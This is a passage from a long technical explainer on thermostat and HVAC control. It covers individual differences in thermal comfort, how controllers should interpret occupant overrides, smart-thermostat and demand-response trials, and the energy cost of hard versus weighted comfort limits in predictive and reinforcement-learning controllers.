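| A few people are cold-sensitive | They stay cold at temperatures that suit everyone else | Provide heated chairs or warmer seats |

The wrong repair can make things worse. If the air system delivers too much cold air, entering a new metabolic rate in the software will change the target without warming the room. If the setpoint was too low, raising the metabolic correction until complaints stop may seem to work in July, but it will also raise the heating target in January. Parkinson and colleagues recommend warmer summer setpoints, better control of airflow and supply temperature, fans for people who become too warm, and personal devices for those who need something different.

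Automated control changes when the problem is likely to occur. In summer, an energy-saving optimizer with a band of 23 to 26 °C will hold an office near 26 °C, close to the 25.8 °C that women preferred in the chamber tests. In winter, it will hold the room near the lower limit, 20 °C for a normal European office. The evidence for a sex difference is strongest in cool rooms, and Rupp and colleagues' warning about cold-sensitive people concerns lower indoor temperatures. An operator who replaces a badly set thermostat with an optimizer may therefore end complaints of cold in summer but get more in winter. To prevent this, the operator could raise the winter limit or provide heated chairs before lowering the temperature.

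A controller that follows the majority vote would not solve this, since cold-sensitive people were only a third of the workers in the Tokyo office. Parkinson and colleagues also cite research in which the gap between men's and women's comfort widened as more people shared a thermostat.

### Age, illness and changing needs

The evidence on age is less consistent. *Individual difference in thermal comfort* (Wang, de Dear and colleagues, 2018) reviewed laboratory and field studies and found no clear agreement on the size of differences between groups, including age groups. Older people have lower metabolic rates on average, and some research finds they prefer warmer rooms. Parkinson and colleagues found no meaningful difference in satisfaction between age groups, but their office survey would have included few very old people and nobody who had stopped working because of ill health.

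Older people's comfort can also be a poor guide to their safety. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which older men were less sensitive than younger men to warmth on the skin, so a controller that relies on complaints may get none from someone who is at risk. *Sex differences in heat stress vulnerability among middle-aged and older adults* reports that older women reach the limit of their heat tolerance in less extreme heat than older men or middle-aged women do. Those experiments used conditions far hotter than a normal office, so they don't show that 25 °C is too warm, but they are a reason not to assume that women can always tolerate a higher upper limit because they complain of cold more than men do.

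Vellei and colleagues found that women's responses to temperature vary with menstruation, pregnancy and menopause, although the data are limited. A fixed setting for "women" would not account for these changes, which happen over weeks or months, and a personal comfort model would need new votes from the occupant to reflect them.

Other needs are limited to part of the body. In Raynaud's disease, which is more common in women, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. PMV describes the whole body, so a room can count as neutral while someone's hands are painfully cold. Warming the hands directly would probably help more than raising the room temperature by a degree.

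European Category I, intended for people with special needs, only partly addresses these differences. Its higher winter minimum helps people who are sensitive to cold, but its maximum is a degree lower than the normal one, which doesn't help someone who needs 24 °C.

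## What an occupant's override tells the controller

Someone who needs 24 °C in an office that runs at 21 °C may turn up the thermostat. This is an override, a change to a programmed or scheduled setting. Unlike a vote in an app, it needs no reminder, and people rarely bother unless the temperature matters to them, so it seems like ideal evidence for a controller. The program can treat it as evidence that the limit is wrong and should move, or as a disturbance to an efficient schedule that should resume as soon as possible.

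Suppose a worker raises the setpoint from 21 to 23 °C at ten every morning. A learning controller might move the next day's setpoint a quarter of the way towards the temperature the worker chose. Starting on a Monday, it would reach 21.5 °C on Tuesday and about 22.5 °C the following Monday. A controller that treats the change as a disturbance returns to 21 °C after two hours, and the log shows five overrides a week until the worker gives up. The learning controller could change the temperature for everyone because one person was cold after a wet bike ride, but resetting every override could leave a valid complaint unresolved all winter.

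There is a good argument for returning to the schedule after an override. *Your Thermostat Could Be Costing You More Than You Think* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an analysis by Saed Alizamir and colleagues of records that ecobee thermostat owners donated. Some people set a "hold", which keeps the new temperature until somebody cancels it, and then forget about it. They tend to use more energy, so the researchers suggest a reminder or an automatic return to the schedule. But some people who use holds may prefer a warmer house in winter, and an automatic return would make them keep repeating the override.

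A thermostat can also treat overrides differently depending on their direction. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested a Honeywell device that offered to make an override permanent only if it saved energy. A household that accepted every offer would see its schedule drift towards less heating, even if it turned the heating up as often as down.

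Some overrides fit neither interpretation. A few households in the same trial let the heating drop to about 55 °F (13 °C) every morning, then raised it by 10 °F or more when they got home, at a different time each day. They raised it because they were home, not because they objected to the schedule. A controller that learned a warmer daytime setpoint from these overrides would heat the house while it was empty.

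### A trial in which smart thermostats saved nothing

Brandon's team recruited homeowners at Californian malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. They offered a randomly chosen half the Honeywell thermostat with free professional installation, while the others kept their old ones. The sample had 1,385 households, and 73% of those offered a device had it installed. The researchers then compared the two groups' energy use using 18 months of data, allowing for the households that never got the device.

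The smart thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, but neither change was statistically different from zero. Engineering estimates had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The gas result is more convincing because its 95% confidence interval, from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%, excludes the predicted 4.0% saving. For electricity, the published standard error gives an interval of about 4% either way, so a saving of 1.3% is still possible, although the paper says its main electricity estimate rules it out.

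To explain the missing savings, Brandon and colleagues examined event logs from 372 households with the device. Almost all had programmed a schedule, most on the day of installation, and the schedules were sensible, averaging about 26 °C for cooling and 18 °C for heating. But people overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually for more heating or cooling. The researchers conclude that these overrides undid the savings.

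That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. The researchers had no log of the old thermostats, so they couldn't tell whether the control group changed its settings more or less often. Households with thrifty schedules used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group. However, people who choose a cool house would probably use less gas with any thermostat, and the researchers warn against treating this comparison as causal. In data from 20,000 ecobee thermostats, Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner found that only a small proportion showed behaviour that raised energy use, and the increase was 2 to 4%.

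The Californian households had chosen their own schedules, so when they overrode them on a cold evening, they were changing a temperature they had picked themselves. The override is better evidence of what they found comfortable, because they made it while feeling 18 °C and had only guessed how that would feel when they set the schedule. An engineer who wants to save energy will still favour the schedule.

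### Automation that did save energy

Later trials have had better results. Brandon and colleagues cite two utility studies, published between 2016 and 2018, that found savings of roughly 1 to 6% and that they consider sounder than most. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (2021), Blonz, Palmer and colleagues report a trial from summer 2019. They encouraged randomly chosen owners of ecobee smart thermostats in Ontario to turn on a software feature that responds to electricity prices. It cools the house while power is cheap, then raises the setpoint by 1 to 4 °F (0.6 to 2.2 °C) during the most expensive hours, from 11 am to 5 pm. Users set its strength from 1 to 5 and can override it at any time.

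The feature cut the air conditioner's running time in those hours by about 44 minutes a day, or 88%. This saved 1.6 to 2.2 kWh a day, worth 22 to 29 Canadian cents. People rarely turned the feature off or changed its strength. They seldom overrode it either, but when they did, they cancelled out that day's savings. Blonz and colleagues argue that this was more than inertia, since people occasionally overrode the feature and so knew how.

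The two trials are consistent with each other. The Californians had to save energy through their own schedules, whereas in Ontario the software made the change and timed it for when electricity was expensive. In about two-thirds of the Ontario homes, people were usually out during the day, and the feature saved energy there without making anyone less comfortable. Nobody overrides the controller in an empty house, so a low override rate partly reflects how often people were out.

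### Overriding the utility

In a demand-response event, a utility or its contractor adjusts thousands of thermostats at once for a few hours to reduce demand on the grid. Households sign up in return for a payment. They can usually override the change, but may lose some of the money if they do.

Published override rates range from about 15% to 35%. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021), which used data from 6,389 North American thermostats, gives an opt-out rate of 14.8% for California's 2019 season. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a figure of up to 30% of households. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, a later analysis of ecobee data, puts the rate at 35%. In *Effects of occupant thermostat override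 behavior on residential demand response*, a simulation based on 701 Quebec households, occupants overrode winter changes about 21% of the time.

These rates are hard to compare because some count households and others count events or time. The rate also depends on how long the event lasts. If 10% of the people who haven't yet overridden do so each hour, 19% will have overridden after two hours and 34% after four. Some Californian schemes routinely drop participants who opt out often, which lowers the rate without making anyone more comfortable.

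Larger and faster temperature changes seem to provoke more overrides. Sarran and colleagues linked overrides to rapid changes in indoor conditions and to the amount of pre-cooling before an event. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) studied 27,764 thermostats and found that people who changed the setting by 2 °F (1.1 °C) did so after about 30 minutes on average, while those who changed it by 8 °F (4.4 °C) did so after about 15. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 American households, lists indoor and outdoor temperature among the main predictors of overrides, along with housing type, earlier overrides and exposure to earlier events.

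The same adjustment can affect two homes differently. Kane and Sharma point out that people who try to save energy may already keep their homes at the edge of what they find comfortable. If a utility adds 4 °F to every setpoint, a home at 72 °F goes to 76 °F (24.4 °C), while one at 78 °F goes to 82 °F (27.8 °C). The household that was already saving energy has more reason to override the change, and the utility may then count that household as uncooperative.

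Developers can train a controller to expect overrides. *CityLearn v2* (2024) describes simulation software in which a program lowers heating setpoints by 1.1 °C for three or four hours, and simulated occupants can change them back every hour. Electricity use during these periods still fell by about 17%, and the learning controllers reduced the number of overrides over time. Reducing overrides is a reasonable goal, but a controller could achieve it by keeping people comfortable or by making the biggest changes in homes where nobody objects.

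### Locked thermostats in Colorado and surprised owners in Texas

*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* warns that utilities could greatly overestimate the value of these schemes to the grid if they ignore overrides. In an emergency, a utility can avoid the problem by disabling the override.

In August 2022, Xcel Energy locked customers in Colorado out of their thermostats. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the company confirmed that 22,000 customers lost control for hours. One customer, whose thermostat was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C) when it was 90 °F outside, had always been able to override the thermostat's messages before. Others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C). All had joined the scheme voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and WPXI reports that this was the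 first lock in its six years.

Because the override was disabled, a controller trained on that afternoon's log would have no record of objections to 79 °F. Engineers who use override rates to judge comfort therefore need to leave out any period when people couldn't override the controller.

In Texas, the dispute in June 2021 was about whether people had agreed to remote control. Click2Houston's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that the utility CenterPoint said it had run a test on 16 June through EnergyHub, a company that enrols households and adjusts their thermostats. Gizmodo's *Texas power companies are remotely raising temperatures* reports that some Houston-area residents had joined without realizing it, through a promotion that offered entry into a sweepstakes. The television host Tucker Carlson said that power companies had raised people's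 thermostats without permission. PolitiFact called his claim a distortion, and EnergyHub describes its schemes as entirely opt-in. The residents had legally given permission, but someone who doesn't know that a utility can change the thermostat may not think to override it, and may call a repairman instead.

A similar complaint about Xcel spread online in August 2026, when a woman in Colorado said she could not set her thermostat below 79 °F. The Daily Dot could not verify her account (*Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC*, 2026). Such schemes are also expanding beyond thermostats. Martucci (2026) reports in *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant* that the thermostat company Renew Home has become Everyday Electric and now offers a "whole-home" scheme.

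### Why people leave the thermostat alone

Uncomfortable occupants often do nothing that a controller can detect. Karjalainen surveyed 1,000 Finnish office workers for *The characteristics of usable room temperature control* (2007). In winter, 28% felt uncomfortably cold at work at least once a week, and in summer 42% felt uncomfortably hot. Yet fewer than 20% of those with a thermostat used it weekly, and about 60% used it less than once a month or never. When they were cold at work, 58% said they mainly put on more clothes, while 17% adjusted a thermostat or used an extra heater.

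For *User problems with individual temperature control in offices* (2007), Karjalainen and Koistinen visited 27 office workers in 13 buildings and asked them to demonstrate their controls. Some workers didn't know they had a control, and one thermostat was hidden behind a panel. Ten had a wall thermostat that was too high or blocked by furniture. Four left the controls alone because they thought only service staff were allowed to touch them.

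Karjalainen and Koistinen found that some working thermostats had much the same effect as the dummy ones that managers are often said to install to keep staff quiet. Some rooms had a wall thermostat for cooling and a separate radiator valve for heating, and workers who found the thermostat assumed it was the only control. When they turned it up in winter, nothing happened, because it controlled only the cooling. Several stayed cold for a long time with the radiator valve fully closed.

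Even when people use the right control, the temperature they set may not be the one they want. The workers typically turned the dial all the way up or down because they didn't know how far to turn it and wanted a quick result. A learning controller would treat the end of the dial as their preferred temperature. People also misjudge how warm a given number of degrees will feel. In Karjalainen's wider survey of about 3,000 Finns, 41% said they wanted their living room cooler in summer than in winter, although comfort research suggests that most people would feel cold at the summer temperatures they named.

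Sharing a room makes overrides harder still. The office workers felt they had less control over the temperature in open-plan offices and in rooms for three or more than in rooms for one or two. Because changing the temperature in a shared room affects everyone, some people would probably rather wear a coat than start an argument.

Of the Finns who lived with a spouse, 36% said people in their household preferred different temperatures. In those households, 65% of respondents said a woman wanted more warmth, but 51% said a man used the thermostat more, compared with 35% who said a woman did. In many of these homes, a controller that learned from overrides might therefore learn mostly from the person who prefers a cooler room.

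### Three people out of forty

Suppose 40 people share an open-plan office with one thermostat, which the schedule sets to 21 °C in winter. In a month of 22 working days, the log shows 12 overrides, all to 23 °C. Three people made all of them, but the log doesn't record who changed the setting.

The learning controller from the earlier example has received 12 requests for 23 °C and none for a cooler room, so it ends the month at about 22.9 °C. The controller that reverts after two hours keeps the office at 23 °C for 24 of its 176 working hours and at 21 °C for the rest. A manager who knows that only three people made the requests might conclude that the other 37 are satisfied. Dissatisfaction would then be 7.5%, within the 10% that the normal European category allows.

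Suppose the manager then asks all 40. Either of these results would be consistent with the log:

| | Many are cold | Only three are cold |
|---|---|---|
| Want it warmer | 18 | 3 |
| Want no change | 17 | 25 |
| Want it cooler | 5 | 12 |
| Sensible response | Raise the setpoint | Keep the setpoint and give the three heated chairs |

In the first case, the learning controller moves in the right direction, though perhaps too far. In the second, it makes the office warmer for 12 people who already wanted it cooler, for the sake of three. The reverting controller leaves most of the 18 cold people cold in the first case, but does little harm in the second.

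Karjalainen's survey gives a rough idea of which case is more likely. If 17% of cold people use the thermostat, three people using it would suggest that about 18 are cold. If only three people were cold, the chance that all three would use it is about 1 in 200. But the 17% includes people who used extra heaters, and many of those surveyed had their own rooms. Three people sitting next to the thermostat are also far more likely to use it than someone across the floor. Asking everyone would be much safer, and 29 replies would be enough under ASHRAE's new survey rule.

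### The value of being able to change it

A building operator who disables overrides to protect the schedule may make occupants less tolerant of the temperature. In Karjalainen's survey, people who felt more in control were also more satisfied with the temperature, both at home and at work. On a five-point scale, they rated their control at 2.1 to 2.3 in offices and 3.3 to 3.9 at home, and their satisfaction at 3.0 to 3.2 in offices and 3.7 to 4.0 at home. This is only a correlation, and homes differ from offices in other ways, such as how freely people can choose what to wear.

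Brager's comparison of people with more and less window control in one Berkeley office is stronger evidence, and the field surveys behind the adaptive model support the same conclusion. *Individual Thermal Control in the Workplace and Changes in Thermal Preferences* compared Norwegian offices where everyone had their own window, heating and cooling with British open-plan offices that offered much less control. It recommends letting people adjust their surroundings instead of looking for one optimum temperature.

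The Ontario trial shows that many households will accept a warmer house for part of the day if they can change the temperature back. But every household could override the software, so the trial can't show how many would have accepted the same temperatures without that option.

Karjalainen's guidelines recommend controls that give clear feedback and have a fast, adequate effect on the room, although a thermostat that does nothing might reassure people for a while. One of the prototype displays showed the current temperature, the chosen temperature, how long the room would take to reach it, and the available range, 19 to 23 °C. All 42 people who tested the prototypes said they would like a control of that kind. After every override, a display like this could also prompt people to say whether the change is for today or for every day, so the program would no longer have to infer it.

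## Hard limit or weighted cost: how strictness changes the controller

After an engineer sets the comfort limits, the controller still needs a rule for when keeping to them is expensive. It can be told never to exceed them, or to weigh discomfort against the cost of electricity. The choice determines whether occupants get warmer or the energy bill rises on a hot afternoon.

### The two formulations

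For each time step k, usually 15 minutes, let e be the energy the building uses and v the violation in kelvin-hours (K h). The hard formulation is

minimize Σ eₖ, subject to vₖ = 0 at every step

and the soft formulation is

minimize Σ (eₖ + w × vₖ)

The weight w is a price. It sets how much energy the controller should spend to avoid one kelvin-hour outside the band.

Suppose an office has an upper limit of 26 °C and needs 40 kWh to hold that temperature through an eight-hour day. Running at 27 °C would save 4 kWh, 28 °C would save 7 and 29 °C would save 9. Each degree over the limit adds 8 K h of violation, and the controller can choose only whole degrees. The table shows the energy plus the penalty, in kWh, for four weights.

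| w (kWh per K h) | 26 °C | 27 °C | 28 °C | 29 °C | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 29 °C |
| 0.3 | 40 | 38.4 | 37.8 | 38.2 | 28 °C |
| 0.4 | 40 | 39.2 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 27 °C |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40.8 | 42.6 | 45.4 | 26 °C |

The first degree above the limit saves 4 kWh and adds 8 K h of exceedance, a saving of 0.5 kWh per K h. This is the limit's shadow price, the energy the building would save per kelvin-hour if the limit were relaxed slightly. When w is higher than the shadow price, the penalty for exceeding the limit always outweighs the energy saved, so the soft formulation gives the same answer as the hard one. Raising w from 0.6 to 600 would not change that answer. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty.

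The shadow price changes with the weather. On a hotter day, allowing the first degree above 26 °C might save 6 kWh, or 0.75 kWh per K h. A controller with a weight of 0.6 that had held the room at 26 °C all month would then let it get warmer.

A penalty is exact only if it grows in proportion to the violation. Some engineers square the violation instead, which adds almost no penalty for the first tenth of a degree, so the controller always exceeds the limit slightly. If relaxing the limit saves 0.5 kWh per K h, a weight of 0.6 on the squared violation leaves the room about 0.4 K too warm, and a weight of 6 reduces that to about 0.04 K.

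In model predictive control (MPC), engineers write the penalty with a slack variable, s. The predicted temperature must stay between the lower limit minus s and the upper limit plus s, and the objective includes a penalty that increases with s. Without slack, the optimizer would find no valid plan on a day when the chiller was too small to keep the temperature within the limits. Engineers therefore often implement "hard" limits as slack with a very large weight, so that the controller minimizes the violation before energy use.

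Reinforcement learning (RL) needs another method, because a trained controller picks its actions without solving an optimization problem each time. Researchers describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The controller maximizes its expected reward while a second total, the expected violation, stays below an allowance d. Most methods enforce this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which takes the place of w and changes during training:

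new λ = old λ + η × (expected violation − d)

The program keeps λ between zero and a maximum, and η scales each adjustment. In the office example, suppose λ starts at 0.2, with η = 0.01 and d = 0. The room runs at 29 °C, a violation of 24 K h, so λ rises to 0.44. The room then runs at 27 °C, a violation of 8 K h, so λ rises to 0.52. This is above the shadow price, so the violations stop and λ stays at 0.52.

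The engineer no longer has to guess the weight, but the protection is weaker than it would be with a limit on every step. The allowance applies to an average over many simulated days, so the controller can stay within it despite one very bad afternoon if the others are good.

### From temperature bands to weighted rewards

Early predictive controllers used temperature limits, and researchers later tried putting Fanger's PMV model inside the optimizer. Freire, Oliveira and Mendes (2005), in *Thermal Comfort Based Predictive Controllers for Building Heating Systems*, compared both approaches in a simulated Brazilian room. One controller had hard limits of 22 and 26 °C and used the range between them to bring humidity close to 40%. Another minimized the square of PMV. Both kept PMV within ±0.5, and the second kept it closer to zero.

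The PMV controller had no sensors for clothing, activity or radiant heat, so it assumed 0.66 clo, desk work, and walls at the same temperature as the air. Freire and colleagues pointed out that if the controller kept a room neutral for a seated person, someone walking around in it would have a PMV close to +1.

Some newer controllers also use PMV as a limit. In *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025) report that a simulated controller cut annual HVAC electricity by 34.7% and kept PMV within ±0.5 for 98.3% of occupied time. The 98.3% figure doesn't show how comfortable the rooms were, because a PMV of +0.49 all summer would count the same as a PMV of zero.

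An RL controller needs a single number to maximize, so researchers combined energy and comfort in a weighted reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe the standard form as an energy cost plus a penalty for each zone outside its band. Wei and colleagues used this form in one of the first applications of deep RL to HVAC. The ratio of the weights on the two terms sets the trade-off between energy and comfort.

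Researchers have chosen that ratio in many ways:

- *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) mostly gives energy and comfort a weight of 0.5 each, as the most even-handed choice when the field has no agreed reward.
- Arroyo, Spiessens and Helsen (2022), in *Comparison of Optimal Control Techniques for Building Energy Management*, made discomfort count about ten times as much as cost.
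- Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, let the weights change with the outdoor temperature.

Even with equal weights, the balance between energy and comfort in the reward depends on the scaling constants that make watts and degrees comparable. Doubling the constant for degrees has the same effect as doubling the weight on comfort.

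The largest survey of these choices is a 2025 review by E. Togashi. According to Liebeskind and colleagues, Togashi found 68 different reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial. Nearly every research group therefore defined a good result differently, and a study that reports a 20% saving may have given discomfort less weight than one that reports 10%.

The reward's measure of comfort can also depend on the available sensors. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a fixed range of 20 to 26 °C and leaves out PMV because the test system lacked the sensors for it.

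### Twelve weights in one simulated house

In November 2026 Liebeskind and colleagues published the most direct test of strictness. They ran both MPC and RL in the same house, each with both treatments of comfort. Earlier comparisons had usually paired MPC with one treatment and RL with the other, so nobody could tell whether the algorithm or the treatment had caused the difference in results.

The house is a standard simulation of a 192 m² home in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. A family of five is home before 7 am and after 8 pm on weekdays, and all weekend. Each simulated fortnight had its own random temperature band around 22.5 °C, which widened to as much as 10 K either side when the family was out. The changeover times also varied by up to an hour.

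The soft controllers were an MPC and two common RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The researchers ran each at twelve weights, which correspond to about 0.08 to 8 kWh per K h for the whole house. The hard controllers were an MPC with a weight 500 times the largest of the twelve, and versions of the two RL algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over three fortnights outside summer.

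| Method | Energy, soft (largest of the 12 weights) | Violation, soft | Energy, hard | Violation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 kWh/m² | 6.5 K h | 2.30 kWh/m² | 4.3 K h |
| SAC | 2.11 kWh/m² | 13.1 K h | 2.81 kWh/m² | 7.5 K h |
| DDPG | 2.13 kWh/m² | 14.3 K h | 2.76 kWh/m² | 12.7 K h |

Hard limits raised energy use by about 7% in MPC and by 30 to 33% in RL. They cut violation by 11 to 43% but couldn't eliminate it, partly because some fortnights began with the house already outside the band. An ordinary controller that aimed for 0.2 K above the lower limit did much worse, with 59 K h of violation and energy use of 2.50 kWh/m². About half of its violation came in the two hours after the band changed, because it did not heat the house before the family returned.

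The 30% figure depends on the maximum the researchers chose for the multiplier, so it does not apply to hard limits in RL generally. They set the allowance d to zero, but the violation could never reach zero, so the multiplier rose in every run until it hit that maximum, equivalent to about 400 kWh per K h. The researchers acknowledge that a different maximum would have given a different percentage.

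At the smallest weights, the optimal plan was not to heat at all, which left the house about 7 K below the band on average. Most of the change in energy use came between weights equivalent to 0.2 and 1.6 kWh per K h. Above that range, each further improvement in comfort took much more energy. At the lower weights, avoiding one kelvin-hour outside the band took 0.08 to 0.6 kWh. Moving from the largest soft weight to the hard limit took about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided in MPC and 75 kWh in DDPG. At the flat tariff of about €0.25 per kWh that Arroyo and colleagues list for the same simulated house, avoiding one kelvin-hour costs 2 to 15 cents at the lower weights and more than €3 for MPC's final step to the hard limit.

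Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that how a controller treats and weights comfort affects energy use more than the algorithm does. At the largest soft weight, the three methods' energy use was within about 2%, though the MPC had half the violation. The algorithm matters a good deal when the limits are hard, since the RL controllers then used at least 20% more energy than the MPC. The MPC also had the advantage of perfect forecasts of the weather and of the heat the family would give off.

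The family exists only as a timetable and a source of heat, so the experiment can show how much energy it takes to avoid a kelvin-hour, but not whether occupants would value avoiding it. Changing the limits might matter as much as enforcing them more strictly. In Hoyt and colleagues' simulations of American offices, lowering the heating setpoint by 1.1 °C saved about 10% of HVAC energy, compared with the 7% difference between the soft and hard MPC. The buildings are very different, so this is only a rough comparison.

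### A weight that works in one building and fails in the next

Tuning a weight by trial may work for a single building, but companies want to install the same software in many. A team in Ljubljana tested this in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* using a competition in which one controller has to run simulated commercial buildings it has never seen. The score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each.

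The team ran the same MPC with a hard limit and with several soft weights. On the 30 training scenarios, the best soft weight scored 0.2% better than the hard limit. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit on average. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix but made no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. A weight about a third as large scored 7.5% worse than the hard limit in training and 379% worse in the new buildings, because the controller gave up comfort in almost all of them. The shadow price varies with the building and the climate, so a weight is safe everywhere only if it is large enough to act as a hard limit.

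This result depends on how heavily the competition's scoring weights comfort. The team estimated that the shadow price in the training buildings was equivalent to a comfort weight of about 0.15, a quarter of the competition's 0.6. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight below 0.15, a soft limit did better, by up to 28%. There is therefore a clear mathematical rule for choosing between the formulations, but applying it requires knowing how much weight comfort should have.

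The researchers also trained RL controllers. Under the theory of exact penalties, a fixed penalty well above the shadow price should have produced the same behaviour as a hard limit, but the controller trained with one never learned to stay in the band. The researchers suspect that a single reward shared by all the zones made it hard to learn which zone had caused the penalty. A controller with a Lagrange multiplier ended with the best overall score of the three RL methods.

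A third controller used projection, which means it used a model of the building to replace any action likely to take a room outside the band with the nearest action that should keep it inside. It kept rooms inside the band from the start, and at the end of training its comfort loss was less than a tenth of the multiplier controller's. However, its energy use and emissions got worse with long training, and the team could not identify why.

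The problem grows with the number of buildings. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, describes setting the same trade-off in every building with one set of weights as "extremely challenging, if not impossible". The benchmark divides each term by a typical value for the building before weighting it. This puts energy and comfort on similar scales, but it doesn't account for whether the people in a given building mind the heat.

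### Saving money while using more energy

A variable electricity price makes it harder to choose a weight, because the savings from breaking the limit change by the hour. Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, simulated a 100 m² office in Indiana for a summer month. Electricity cost about 22 cents per kWh from noon to 6 pm and 8 cents at other times, and the room had to stay between 21.5 and 23.5 °C during working hours. They trained ordinary RL controllers with penalties from 0.01 to 10 and compared them with constrained RL and with two MPCs that had a perfect model of the building.

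| Controller | Electricity | Cost | Violation in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC minimizing energy | 184 kWh | $29.70 | none |
| MPC minimizing cost | 193 kWh | $23.00 | none |
| Ordinary RL, penalty 0.01 | 185 kWh | $21.90 | 39 K h |
| Ordinary RL, penalty 10 | 217 kWh | $27.20 | 0.1 K h |
| Constrained RL | 240 kWh | $24.90 | 0.3 K h |

(The ordinary RL rows are for one of the two algorithms they tried, and the last row is for the better of two constrained versions.)

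Constrained RL kept temperatures close to the comfort band without a tuned penalty. It still needed a small allowance for violations, because training became unstable at zero. It used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimizing MPC but cut the bill by 16%, because it cooled the building in advance at the cheap rate. A hard comfort limit keeps occupants from getting too warm, but whether the controller saves energy depends on what it minimizes.

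In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Building Demand Response*, an earlier conference paper, Sanchez and Cai argue that discomfort is hard to price because people perceive and tolerate it differently. They also note that their penalty ignores occupants' perceptions and counts only departures from the set limits. The constraint that replaced it has the same limitation. Constrained reinforcement learning removes the disputed price but keeps the band of 21.5 to 23.5 °C, whose upper limit is below the temperature that seated people in light clothes preferred in Fanger's experiments.

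### A budget in kelvin-hours

A building manager would struggle to say whether the weight w should be 0.4 or 4, but might be able to say how far outside the band the rooms may go. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) designed an MPC that lets the user set an average violation per time step instead of a weight. The controller tracks the violations so far. When they are below the budget, it widens the band, by up to 1 K in the simulations. When they exceed the budget, it returns to a slightly narrower band than the user asked for, to leave a margin for prediction errors.

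A budget of 0.02 K h per quarter-hour allows an average of 0.08 K outside the band, or 1.92 K h a day. In the same simulated Brussels house, with a fixed band of 21 to 25 °C when occupied, the controller finished at an average of 0.0198 K h over 20 runs. With a budget of 0.05, it finished at 0.0496. The larger budget allowed two and a half times as much violation but cut energy use by only another 3%, a saving of about 0.4 kWh for each extra kelvin-hour. Given that figure, a manager might well decide that the extra discomfort wasn't worth it.

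Shi and Jones then ran the system in an occupied house in Switzerland. After talking to the residents, they set the lower limit at 21.5 °C, falling to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine. They also used the residents' feedback to decide how much the floor temperature should count. Few other experiments on strictness have let the people in the building influence the limits. Two six-day trials used just under their budgets of 0.015 and 0.030. A third used little more than half of its budget of 0.050 because the weather was mild. The trials took place in different weather, so they can't show how much energy the method saved.

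An average can still understate the discomfort people experience. In the simulated house, the band is very wide while the family is out, so those hours add to the budget without using any of it. On a weekday with a budget of 0.02, the controller could use the whole day's 1.92 K h in the 11 hours when people are home, an average of 0.17 K instead of 0.08 K. Counting only occupied hours would fix this. A total in kelvin-hours also can't limit how cold any single hour gets, so the cap on how far the band can widen matters.

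### Why the room ends up at the edge

Neither the hard nor the soft formulation penalizes discomfort inside the band, and this matters more to occupants than the difference between the two. Every degree of heating or cooling uses energy, so a controller that minimizes energy stays near the upper limit in summer and the lower one in winter. The Ljubljana team make the same point about their hard-limit controller, for which the permitted action that uses the least energy lies on the boundary.

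Suppose the upper limit is set at 26 °C but should be 25 °C for the people in the room. A thermostat set to 24.5 °C, with a swing of half a degree either way, never goes above 25 °C, so the mistake affects nobody. A controller that minimizes energy use holds the room at 26 °C throughout every hot eight-hour working day. Measured against the correct limit, that is 8 K h of violation a day, or 480 K h over 60 hot days, but the controller records none. An equally large mistake in the lower limit would do no harm until winter.

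Published temperature records mostly support this. In Sanchez and Cai's simulation, the energy-minimizing MPC kept the office at the upper limit whenever it needed cooling. The cost-minimizing MPC instead cooled the office well below the limit before noon, then let it warm up while electricity was expensive. Occupants would then have cool mornings and warm afternoons, so an error in either limit could affect them.

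The Swiss house is better evidence because it is a real building. In the three trials, the average temperature was between 21.6 and 21.7 °C, close to the lower limit of 21.5 °C that applied at night and on dull days. Under the heat pump's own controller, the average had been 22.1 °C in February. But the heating was almost off for the last three days of the third trial, so the weather explains part of that result.

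Freire and colleagues' simulation shows that a hard band alone doesn't push the room temperature to the edge of the band. Their controller had limits of 22 and 26 °C but was designed to improve humidity instead of saving energy, and the temperature varied within the band. Room temperatures also drift through the middle of the band in mild weather, when rooms need neither heating nor cooling.

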